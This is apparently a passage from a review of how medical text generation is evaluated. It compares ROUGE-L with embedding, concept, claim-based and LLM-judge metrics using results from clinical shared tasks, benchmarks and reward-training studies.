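AlignScore uses a language model to estimate whether one text supports another, and SARI is an overlap metric for simplified text. When systems were ranked by whether they answered the question, BERTScore put about 78% of the pairs of systems in the same order as the students did, and ROUGE-1 about 72%. Soni and Demner-Fushman do not name ROUGE-L, scored against the clinician's answer, among the stronger metrics. When ROUGE-L is scored against the note, its coefficients for use of evidence correspond to putting 63% to 69% of pairs in the right order.

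The choice of reference could reverse a ranking. Systems whose answers closely resembled the note tended to do worse at answering the question, because low-marked answers usually restated the evidence without addressing what the patient had asked. A metric that compares answers with the source note therefore favours copying, which improves one quality of the answers but makes them worse at addressing the question.

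The human marks were noisy too, with all three students giving the same mark for answering the question in only 40% of cases. But a ranking based on one student's mark per answer had a Kendall coefficient of 0.96 with the ranking based on all three. This figure is raised by the one mark also being among the three, but it still shows that averaging 100 noisy marks per system is enough to rank systems that differ clearly.

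Ranking was easier in this study than it often is, because the word limit kept the answers similar in length and the systems varied widely in quality, with average similarity to the clinicians' answers ranging from 15% to 36%. The marks also cover clinical correctness only in part, since an answer earned credit for using the evidence if the note supported even one of its statements. The raters were students, though a physician reviewed their first marks.

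### Leaderboards that average several metrics

Competition organisers often average ROUGE-L with other metrics, hoping that the metrics' weaknesses cancel out. For example, in the 2024 competition "Discharge Me!", 16 teams generated the hospital course and patient instructions sections of discharge summaries from MIMIC records. The final score was the plain average of eight metrics on 250 hidden cases, and five of the eight (BLEU-4, ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L and METEOR) measure word overlap (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Overview of the First Shared Task on Clinical Text Generation*).

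Six clinicians then rated the six best teams from 1 to 5, three clinicians per team. Their overall ranking matched the automatic ranking exactly.

| Team | Automatic average | ROUGE-L | Clinicians' average | Hospital course: correctness | Hospital course: completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WisPerMed | 0.332 | 0.308 | 3.38 | 3.67 | 3.67 |
| HarmonAI Lab at Yale | 0.300 | 0.284 | 2.90 | 2.59 | 3.52 |
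| aehrc | 0.297 | 0.284 | 2.79 | 3.05 | 2.31 |
| EPFL-MAKE | 0.289 | 0.262 | 2.72 | 2.83 | 3.29 |
| UF-HOBI | 0.286 | 0.275 | 2.58 | 3.36 | 2.48 |
| de ehren | 0.284 | 0.265 | 2.34 | 2.99 | 2.28 |

ROUGE-L alone matched the clinicians' ranking of the teams fairly well. It put 12 of the 15 pairs of teams in the same order, with one tie and two pairs reversed, for a Kendall coefficient of 0.69.

The exact match is partly due to luck. The clinicians' averages for the second, third and fourth teams were within 0.2 points of one another, they rated only 25 cases, and most pairs of clinicians agreed poorly. Nobody rated the ten teams further down, so we don't know whether the match would hold for them.

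The automatic ranking also barely matched the ratings for correctness, the quality that matters most for safety, in the hospital course section. Yale's team was second overall but last of the six for the correctness of that section. Across the six teams, the automatic ranking had a Kendall coefficient of 0.07 with the section's correctness and 0.73 with its completeness. The comparison is imperfect because the automatic average covers both sections of the summary. For the patient instructions, the coefficient for correctness was also 0.73.

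Some teams took length into account. For each section, the winner, WisPerMed, generated text with several models and used the output of the best-scoring model whose text was between 100 and 180 words, because the team had found that longer texts often contained repetition or hallucinations. Such a rule can raise an overlap score, but it doesn't seem to have hurt quality, since clinicians also rated this team's hospital courses the most correct and complete. Guo, Farnan and colleagues (2024), in *QUB-Cirdan at "Discharge Me!"*, used retrieval to predict how many words each section should have. They used a model without fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) and came tenth with a ROUGE-L of 0.205.

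Teams also used the averaged score to choose between their own models. In *e-Health CSIRO at "Discharge Me!" 2024*, Liu, Nicolson and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six models. They submitted PRIMERA, which has 447 million parameters, because it averaged 29.2 out of 100, compared with 28.1 for Llama 3, which has 8 billion. The two models had nearly equal ROUGE-L scores (25.7 and 25.6).

Among the six teams, the clinicians rated PRIMERA's patient instructions the best and its hospital courses the worst. Liu and colleagues think Llama 3 might have done better on the hospital course, especially on readability. They could not have seen PRIMERA's weakness there from a score averaged over both sections.

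Liu and colleagues also tried models without fine-tuning, including two much larger ones, and these scored between 15 and 17 on validation cases. A model fine-tuned on tens of thousands of notes from one hospital learns what to include, but it also learns that hospital's phrasing and usual length, which are part of h in the simple model above. No clinician compared the two kinds of model, so the competition can't show how much of the gap of more than ten points between them was due to quality.

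An average also gives the most weight to whichever metric varies most. The same organisers ran a competition on chest X-ray reports, scored by the average of five metrics. On the findings section, one system beat another on four of the five, including ROUGE-L (20.5 against 16.0), but ranked below it because it scored 9.4 against 33.7 on CheXbert, which checks for 14 chest conditions. The average probably ranked these two systems correctly, because the one with more shared wording agreed with the references far less often about which conditions were present.

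Averaging helps less when the metrics share a bias. *When Reasoning Hurts* (Faisal, 2026) used the mean of seven metrics to compare notes that three models (GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-E4B) wrote from 326 doctor–patient conversations. The notes followed the SOAP format, with sections for the patient's account, objective findings, assessment and plan. Five of the metrics compare words or characters. The other two, BERTScore and a clinical version of it, varied little between runs (BERTScore stayed between 0.86 and 0.88), so the other five largely determined the ranking.

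Two LLM judges also graded the notes, and their grades matched the composite on the main question. Both rated the notes from GPT-5.4 without reasoning the best, and rated its notes clearly worse with reasoning on. ROUGE-L also fell with reasoning on, from 0.319 to 0.268, a difference large enough to show on almost any measure.

Smaller differences were less consistent. In one condition, Faisal showed each model a single example note from the same collection and told it to copy only the note's style and organisation. The table gives the results without reasoning. The judges' marks run from 1 to 5, and all figures are averages over three collections of conversations.

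| Model | ROUGE-L without → with example | GPT-5.4 mini judge | Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.319 → 0.332 | 4.10 → 4.08 | 4.70 → 4.82 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.321 → 0.343 | 3.99 → 3.95 | 4.50 → 4.59 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.309 → 0.330 | 3.95 → 3.92 | 4.38 → 4.31 |

ROUGE-L rose for all three models, while one judge's marks dipped slightly and the other's rose for some models and fell for others. This is roughly what we would expect if the models' habits had changed but their quality had not. DeepSeek also scored higher than GPT-5.4 on ROUGE-L in both conditions, though by less than the margin of error, while both judges rated GPT-5.4 higher.

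However, the judges' averages combine results that differ between collections. On the largest collection, 250 synthetic conversations, both judges gave all three models higher marks with the example. The falls came from the two smaller collections, one of which has only ten conversations. The judges saw the reference note, so they too may have rewarded a matching style, a risk Faisal points out. No clinician rated the notes.

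### Fine-tuning judged by overlap

Developers often report a rise in ROUGE-L as evidence that fine-tuning has made a model better at medicine. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this claim with a second measure in *When Metrics Disagree*. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 5,000 patient–doctor exchanges that ChatGPT had written using a disease database. On 84 exchanges, ROUGE-L rose from 0.170 to 0.206 (p = 0.01), as did four other overlap metrics.

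They then had GPT-4 grade both models' answers to 20 questions, without telling it which model wrote each answer. It gave the fine-tuned model slightly lower marks on all four criteria, including accuracy, which fell from 2.80 to 2.65 out of 5. None of these differences was significant. Judging by the p-values, a difference would have had to be around two thirds of a point to be significant with so few questions.

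Fine-tuning raised ROUGE-L by a fifth without any detectable gain in judged quality, though the experiment doesn't show that it made the answers worse. The score probably rose without a matching gain because the training and test answers came from the same ChatGPT-written collection, so the model could raise its score by learning how those answers were phrased.

### ROUGE-L as a training reward

Developers can also train a model directly to raise its ROUGE-L. The usual tool is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Zhang, Merck and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary*, did this for the impressions of chest X-ray reports. Their baseline model learned in the ordinary way, by predicting the next word of radiologists' impressions. They then continued training with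 these steps:

1. The model writes one impression by sampling words at random according to its own probabilities, and another by always taking the most probable word.
2. The program computes the reward of each, for example its ROUGE-L against the radiologist's impression.
3. If the sampled impression has the higher reward, the update makes its words more probable. If it has the lower reward, the update makes them less probable. The size of the change is proportional to the difference in reward.

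They kept some weight on ordinary next-word prediction, because earlier work had found that training on the reward alone can make text less readable.

The team compared three rewards: ROUGE-L, factual accuracy, and a mix of the two. For factual accuracy, a rule-based program labelled the chest conditions each impression reported, and the reward was the share of labels that matched the reference. The final test used a factual F-measure, the average of the F-measures for the separate conditions. All figures are on a scale of 0 to 100.

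| Training | Stanford: ROUGE-L | Stanford: factual F | Rhode Island: ROUGE-L | Rhode Island: factual F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 46.6 | 55.9 | 52.2 | 69.3 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 49.5 | 63.2 | 55.7 | 73.3 |
| Factual reward | 48.0 | 65.9 | 52.9 | 75.4 |
| Both | 49.3 | 64.5 | 54.7 | 74.8 |

Training on ROUGE-L alone raised the impressions' factual correctness by 7.3 points at one hospital and 4.0 at the other, about 70% of the gain from rewarding the facts directly. Zhang and colleagues call this their most surprising result because researchers had criticized ROUGE for tracking correctness poorly.

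The baseline's main fault was missing content, which ROUGE-L is good at detecting, and this helps to explain the result. "No significant interval change" appeared in 34% of the baseline's outputs on the Stanford development data, whatever the X-ray showed, compared with 17% of the radiologists' impressions. When the radiologist had listed an effusion and an enlarged heart, this stock sentence shared almost no words with the reference, so a ROUGE-L reward pushed the model towards naming findings. Under the mixed reward, the share of outputs containing the sentence fell to 24%.

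ROUGE-L gives a much weaker signal for single-word errors. Suppose a reference and a model's output each have 20 words, and 12 of them match (F = 0.60). Correcting "left" to "right" raises the reward by 0.05. Leaving the error and adding five stock words that happen to match raises it by 0.16, so the training update is three times as large. As a model improves and its remaining errors get smaller, the reward should become less useful.

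The factual F-measure would not reveal this problem because it only covers whether a condition is present. Zhang and colleagues say they did not study errors such as wrong adjectives, and the labels also would not record a wrong side or severity.

Two radiologists ranked 50 of the outputs without knowing their source, but the only reward-trained model they ranked was the one trained on both rewards. They judged it more factually correct and complete than the baseline in 31% of comparisons and less so in 14%, with the rest ties. On fluency, they preferred it in 7% of comparisons and the baseline in 33%. They judged it more correct than the radiologists' own impressions in 23% of comparisons and less correct in 28%. Nobody rated the model trained on ROUGE-L alone, so the evidence that an overlap reward improves medical accuracy comes entirely from the automatic labels.

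Later work on radiology summaries used rewards built from medical findings. *FactReranker* (2023) describes systems that use CheXbert or RadGraph as the reward, and proposes instead having a second model pick the most factual of several finished candidates. In the 2024 chest X-ray competition, the winning team trained with RadGraph as its reward and added a term to keep the model from falling back on common phrases.

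On findings, that team beat the runner-up by 3.2 points on RadGraph, the metric it had trained on, but was slightly behind on ROUGE-L, BERTScore and CheXbert. It would not have won without the RadGraph lead. The organisers also scored both teams with GREEN, which was not part of the leaderboard or the winner's reward, and the winner was ahead there too, by 36.9 to 35.2. A gain on the training metric needs this kind of outside check, because a higher ROUGE-L from a model trained on ROUGE-L shows only that the training worked as intended.

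## Measures proposed instead, and how they compare

Researchers have proposed many replacements for ROUGE-L, and nearly all are meant to compare meaning instead of wording. Some compare word vectors, medical terms, or individual claims, while others score the whole text against a marking scheme.

### Embedding similarity

BERTScore, like ROUGE-L, compares a generated text with a reference. A language model turns each word of both texts into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers that depends on the word and the words around it. BERTScore then computes the cosine similarity between each generated word's vector and each reference word's vector, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. Precision is the average of the generated words' highest similarities, recall is the average of the reference words' highest similarities, and an F-measure combines them.

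BERTScore values bunch together for two reasons. The word vectors from a language model have a lot in common, so even unrelated words have a fairly high similarity. BERTScore also counts only each word's best match, often out of a hundred or more candidates, which raises the average further. If an unrelated text scores 0.75, for example, answers from bad to excellent all have to fit between 0.75 and 1. This is probably why all five models in Buskila's study scored between 0.843 and 0.848.

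A narrow range of scores is a problem only when differences in quality change the score no more than differences in phrasing do. *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026) had 18 models give short answers to Arabic medical exam questions. The share of answers that human raters accepted ranged from 6.5% to 87.5% across models, while the average BERTScore ranged only from 51.6 to 64.5 out of 100. Claude Opus 4.6 and MedGemma 27B both averaged 60.1, although the raters accepted 87.5% of Claude's answers and 58.5% of MedGemma's.

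BERTScore also changes little when a text loses a negation. If the reference is "do not take ibuprofen if you have kidney disease" and the generated text leaves out "not", eight of the nine reference words still have a near-perfect match. If the best match for "not" has a similarity of 0.6, recall is 8.6/9 = 0.96, precision is close to 1, and F is about 0.98, compared with 0.94 for ROUGE-L. Opposites such as "improved" and "worsened" also tend to have similar vectors, because they occur in the same kinds of sentence. In the test by Zhao and colleagues on rewritten radiology reports, BERTScore scored the version with synonyms above the version with the opposite meaning in only 14.0% of cases, slightly more than ROUGE-L's 11.7%.

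Ben Abacha and colleagues adapted BERTScore by giving medical terms more weight. That should lower the score more when a drug name is wrong, but it would not help with a missing "not", which is not a medical term.

### Medical terms

*ACI-BENCH* (2023) introduced MEDCON, which compares only the medical concepts in a generated text and its reference. A program searches both texts for strings that match entries in the Unified Medical Language System. It keeps only the concepts that belong to seven groups, such as disorders, anatomy, and chemicals and drugs. MEDCON is the F-measure of the overlap between the two sets of concepts.

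MEDCON compares the medical concepts in two texts but ignores what the texts say about them. The ibuprofen reference and the reversed advice both contain ibuprofen and kidney disease, so the reversed advice would get a MEDCON of 1 despite being dangerous. The correct paraphrase, "people with renal impairment should avoid ibuprofen", would get 0.5 if the database lists renal impairment and kidney disease as separate concepts. MEDCON also ignores doses, because none of its seven groups covers numbers.

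The ACI-bench score averages MEDCON with BERTScore, BLEURT (a trained metric) and the mean of three ROUGE scores, including ROUGE-L. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests for language models, still scores ACI-bench notes with the original metrics and without an LLM judge.

RaTEScore, the radiology metric that Zhao and colleagues proposed, deals with negation directly. It has four steps:

1. A trained model finds the medical terms in each report and labels each one as anatomy, an abnormality, a disease, a negated abnormality or a negated disease.
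2. A second model, trained on medical definitions, turns each term into a vector, so that "lung" and "pulmonary" end up close together.
3. The program pairs each term with the most similar term in the other report. If the labels of the two differ, it multiplies their similarity by a penalty.
4. It averages the similarities, with weights that depend on the labels, then does the same in the other direction and combines the two averages as an F-measure.

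Suppose the reference has "no pleural effusion", the generated report has "pleural effusion", and the penalty is 0.4. The names match exactly but the labels differ, so this pair contributes 0.4 instead of 1. If the report has nine other terms that all match, with equal weights, the score is 0.94. A single error still lowers the score only slightly, although unequal weights can make abnormal findings count for more.

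RaTEScore gave the version with synonyms the higher score in 67.0% of cases, far more often than ROUGE-L or BERTScore did, but it still ordered a third of the pairs wrongly. Its Kendall coefficient with the ReXVal error counts was 0.527, a little above ROUGE-L's but below that of report length alone.

The comparison on the RaTE-Eval ratings also somewhat favours RaTEScore, because Zhao and colleagues fitted its penalty and weights to part of that benchmark. The model that finds the terms has an F-measure of only 0.57 on labelled test sentences. None of its five labels is for measurements, so a wrong cyst size would probably have little effect on the score. Zhao and colleagues tested the metric only on radiology reports, where it is now in regular use. *RadSight* (2026), for example, reports RaTEScore instead of ROUGE.

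### Claim checking

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *DOCLENS*, split texts into claims that each state one fact. An evaluator, which is another language model, then decides whether a text entails each claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the text is. DocLens reports three qualities:

- **Completeness** is the share of the reference's claims that the generated text entails (claim recall).
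- **Conciseness** is the share of the generated text's claims that the reference entails (claim precision).
- **Attribution** checks the generated text against its source, such as the conversation. The model that writes the note has to cite source sentences for each statement, and the evaluator checks whether they support it and whether any citation is unnecessary.

The ibuprofen reference contains one claim, that people with kidney disease should not take ibuprofen. The reversed advice does not entail it, and the reference does not entail the reversed advice, so claim recall and claim precision are both 0. For the correct paraphrase, both are 1 if the evaluator treats renal impairment and kidney disease as equivalent. A clinician would want the paraphrase ranked higher, but ROUGE-L gives the reversed advice 0.94 and the paraphrase 0.125.

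The result depends on the evaluator, however. DocLens counts a claim only if the text fully supports it, and a very strict evaluator could object that kidney disease is the broader term, since some people with kidney disease still have normal kidney function. The paraphrase would then not cover everyone in the reference, and its claim recall would be 0.

To compare DocLens with older metrics, Xie and colleagues asked medical experts to rate the completeness of notes generated from ACI-bench conversations. For physical examination sections, DocLens claim recall with GPT-4 as evaluator had a Spearman correlation of 0.79 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.33 for ROUGE-L recall. For the assessment and plan, the correlations were 0.73 for claim recall and −0.39 for ROUGE-L recall. In a separate comparison, they were 0.14 and 0.13 for MEDCON recall, and 0.75 and 0.82 for claim recall.

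These gaps are larger than they would be on ordinary notes because, to save the experts' time, the team only used pairs that the two metrics ranked in opposite orders. The metrics agreed on most pairs, so the figures show which metric is usually right when they disagree, not how well either works overall. The experts also received the reference's list of claims and estimated what share of them each note covered, which is very close to how claim recall is defined. The study did not test conciseness or attribution against the experts' judgments.

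When the open model Mistral replaced GPT-4 as the evaluator, the two preferred the same note in only about 78% of pairs. In one case, the reference claim was that a patient's heart murmur was unchanged. The generated note mentioned the murmur but not that it was unchanged, and Mistral counted the claim as supported, while GPT-4 and the experts did not.

DocLens weights every claim equally, so one dangerous error among 20 claims lowers claim recall by only 0.05. A reader can still locate the error from the list of failed claims, which is not possible from a ROUGE-L score.

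Kalavantavanich, Ponarchar and colleagues (2026), in *ASCRIBE*, address the equal weighting by ranking facts by clinical importance. They work with Thai consultation notes and take their list of facts from the conversation instead of from a doctor's note, so the score doesn't depend on what one doctor chose to write down. A language model sorts the facts into six levels. The top three are facts that affect the diagnosis, facts that affect treatment, and facts that every record must have, such as allergies. The bottom three are facts useful for follow-up, facts for future reference, and irrelevant facts.

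One of their scores, ClaimEntailment, measures what share of all the facts appear in the note. Another, CE-Impact, counts only facts in the top three levels and weights them equally. A missing allergy therefore lowers the score as much as a missing minor symptom, while a missing referral, which belongs to the fourth level, doesn't lower it at all. A third score, SOAPPrecision, is the share of the note's statements that the conversation supports.

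One physician checked the judges on 23 consultations. Cohen's kappa between the physician and the judges was 0.76 for whether a note contained a fact and 0.70 for whether the conversation supported a statement. When the first judge marked a fact as present, the physician agreed 98% of the time, but the judge missed 18% of the facts that the physician found.

Kalavantavanich and colleagues also trained a small model, Gemma-4-E4B, with different rewards. The table gives results on 50 consultations, all with the same basic prompt. The claim-based reward combines completeness and factual support.

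| Training | Supported statements | All facts | Top three levels | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 38.4% | 46.6% | 0.318 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 86.8% | 33.9% | 40.2% | 0.349 |
| Claim-based reward | 83.5% | 61.4% | 70.3% | 0.229 |

Training on ROUGE-L made the notes less complete, whereas the same kind of training had improved the factual scores of chest X-ray impressions. Training on claims made the notes much more complete but lowered their ROUGE-L scores by more than a quarter. The test favored the claim-trained model because it used the same measures as that model's reward, but this does not account for the drop in completeness after training on ROUGE-L.

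### Judges and rubrics

An LLM judge can also grade a whole text directly. The earliest judges gave a single mark, usually after comparing the text with a reference. Many newer benchmarks give the judge a rubric, which lists the criteria physicians have written for each question and the points each criterion is worth. This is an invented rubric for a question about painkillers from a patient with kidney disease.

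| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Advises against ibuprofen | +8 |
| Names a safer painkiller, such as paracetamol | +4 |
| Suggests asking a doctor or pharmacist | +2 |
| Recommends ibuprofen | −8 |

*PanCanBench* (2026), a test on pancreatic cancer, scores an answer by adding the points it earns, subtracting the penalties, dividing by the maximum and multiplying by 100. By that formula, the correct paraphrase would get 8/14 × 100 = 57 and the reversed advice −57. The paraphrase would lose points only for what it leaves out, because no particular wording is required. A rubric can also accept several good answers, while a reference text contains only one.

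The best-known rubric benchmark is OpenAI's HealthBench, from 2025. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop HealthBench's 5,000 health conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the benchmark has 48,000 criteria. GPT-4.1 decides whether an answer meets each criterion.

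OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's decisions with physicians' using macro-F1, the average of the F-measures for "met" and "not met". Random guessing scores about 0.5 and perfect agreement scores 1. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) got 0.707 when it repeated the check on 3,000 of the answers. That is moderate agreement, but The Decoder reports that doctors agree with one another to about the same degree.

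Judges and physicians disagree most about what an answer should contain. On Chinese online consultations, *MedRealMM* (2026) measured GPT-5's agreement with physicians using Gwet's AC1, another chance-corrected coefficient. Agreement was 0.920 for criteria that describe mistakes and 0.768 for criteria that describe good content. This may be because physicians themselves often disagree, as they did in *ClinConsensus* (2026), about plausible answers that only imply an important detail, such as when to go to the emergency department or who should not take a drug.

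The standard for accepting a judge can be low. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) compares its judge with three senior physicians on 159 items. It accepts the judge if its macro-F1 is at least the lower quartile of the physicians' values, or if its 95% confidence interval includes their average. The second rule is easier to meet in a smaller validation study, because the interval is wider.

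### Single answers and whole models

Language-model judges agree only moderately with clinicians on single answers. The same was true of MedHELM's jury, which did not clearly outperform ROUGE-L. *AutoMedEval* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) compared judges with five doctors who had rated answers to medical questions. The Spearman correlation with the doctors' ratings was 0.51 for GPT-4, 0.57 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.63 for AutoMedEval, a 13-billion-parameter model that the team had trained as a medical judge. Agreement among the doctors, measured by the intraclass correlation coefficient, was 0.71.

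The Arabic study found much higher agreement on models' average results. Two final-year medical students marked the 18 models' answers to 100 questions as correct or incorrect. The share of each model's answers that a GPT-5.2 judge accepted correlated closely with the share that the students accepted (Pearson 0.978, Spearman 0.982). BERTScore's correlations were lower, at 0.802 and 0.715. The table shows six of the models.

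| Model | Students: correct | GPT-5.2 judge: correct | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.5% | 64% | 60.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 62% | 64.5 |
| MedGemma 27B | 58.5% | 35% | 60.1 |
| Meditron-3 70B | 51.0% | 27% | 53.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.5% | 7% | 55.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.5% | 2% | 52.2 |

BERTScore ranked Llama 3.1 above Meditron, although the students accepted more than three times as many of Meditron's answers. The judge ranked these two models correctly but was much stricter than the students. Over all 18 models, it accepted 29% of answers on average, while the students accepted 46%. Its marks are therefore good for ranking models but give a poor estimate of how often a model is right.

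A correlation of 0.98 is easier to reach when the models range from nearly always wrong to mostly right. The answers were also only a few words long, which makes them easier to mark than a consultation note. The study did not test ROUGE-L, so it does not show how much worse ROUGE-L would have done.

### Known faults of judges

A judge that compares answers with a reference can score them wrongly when the reference is faulty. In the Arabic study, the students thought that about 6% of the reference answers were wrong. Even a correct reference can be too narrow, as when Buskila's judge gave almost no marks to a cautious answer about alprazolam. Claim precision has the same weakness, because a true and useful claim lowers the score if the reference leaves it out.

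A longer answer can also score higher without being better. Of the 41,180 HealthBench criteria that *Does the Citation Matter?* used, 70% describe content that an answer should include, and a longer answer has more chances to meet them. Claim recall rises with length for the same reason. HealthBench Professional, the 2026 successor for clinicians' own tasks, deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, so a 3,000-character answer loses about 3 points.

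A model used as a grader might favour text from its own family. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians, running GPT-5.4, scored higher on HealthBench Professional than physicians with unlimited time and web access. The grader was also GPT-5.4. Xie and colleagues mention the same possible bias in GPT-4. The Arabic study looked for this bias and found none of note, since GPT-5.2 ranked about the same when it did the marking as when the students did.

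Judges can also be inconsistent. Buskila's judge gave different marks when it graded the same answers about medicines repeatedly. The repeat of the HealthBench check came out very close to the original because an average over thousands of answers varies less than any single mark.

### Cost and repeatability

ROUGE-L takes less computation than grading with a language model. *Does the Citation Matter?* graded 3,474 of Google's AI-generated answers by sending GPT-4.1 a separate request for each criterion, typically 12 per answer and 41,180 requests in all. ROUGE-L would need only one comparison per answer, provided each answer had a reference text. The difference matters most during development, when a team may score every version of a model, and in reinforcement learning, which needs a new score for every text the model samples.

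BERTScore and RaTEScore fall in between. They need a language model but no outside company, and a single graphics card can score thousands of texts. Claim checking and rubrics can also run on local models, but in the DocLens tests local models agreed less well with the experts than GPT-4 did. Rubrics also take a lot of work at the start, because physicians have to write the criteria for every question.

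ROUGE-L gives the same score every time for the same texts, package and settings, so anyone can check a published figure years later. BERTScore and RaTEScore are nearly as reproducible if researchers record which model files they used. If the judge is a commercial model, the company can change or withdraw it. HealthBench used GPT-4.1 as its grader and HealthBench Professional uses GPT-5.4, so a difference between scores on the two may partly reflect the change of grader.

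Using a commercial model as a judge also raises a privacy problem, because scoring real notes means sending patient records outside the hospital. Xie and colleagues advise using a service that complies with US health privacy law. ROUGE-L can run on the hospital's own computers.
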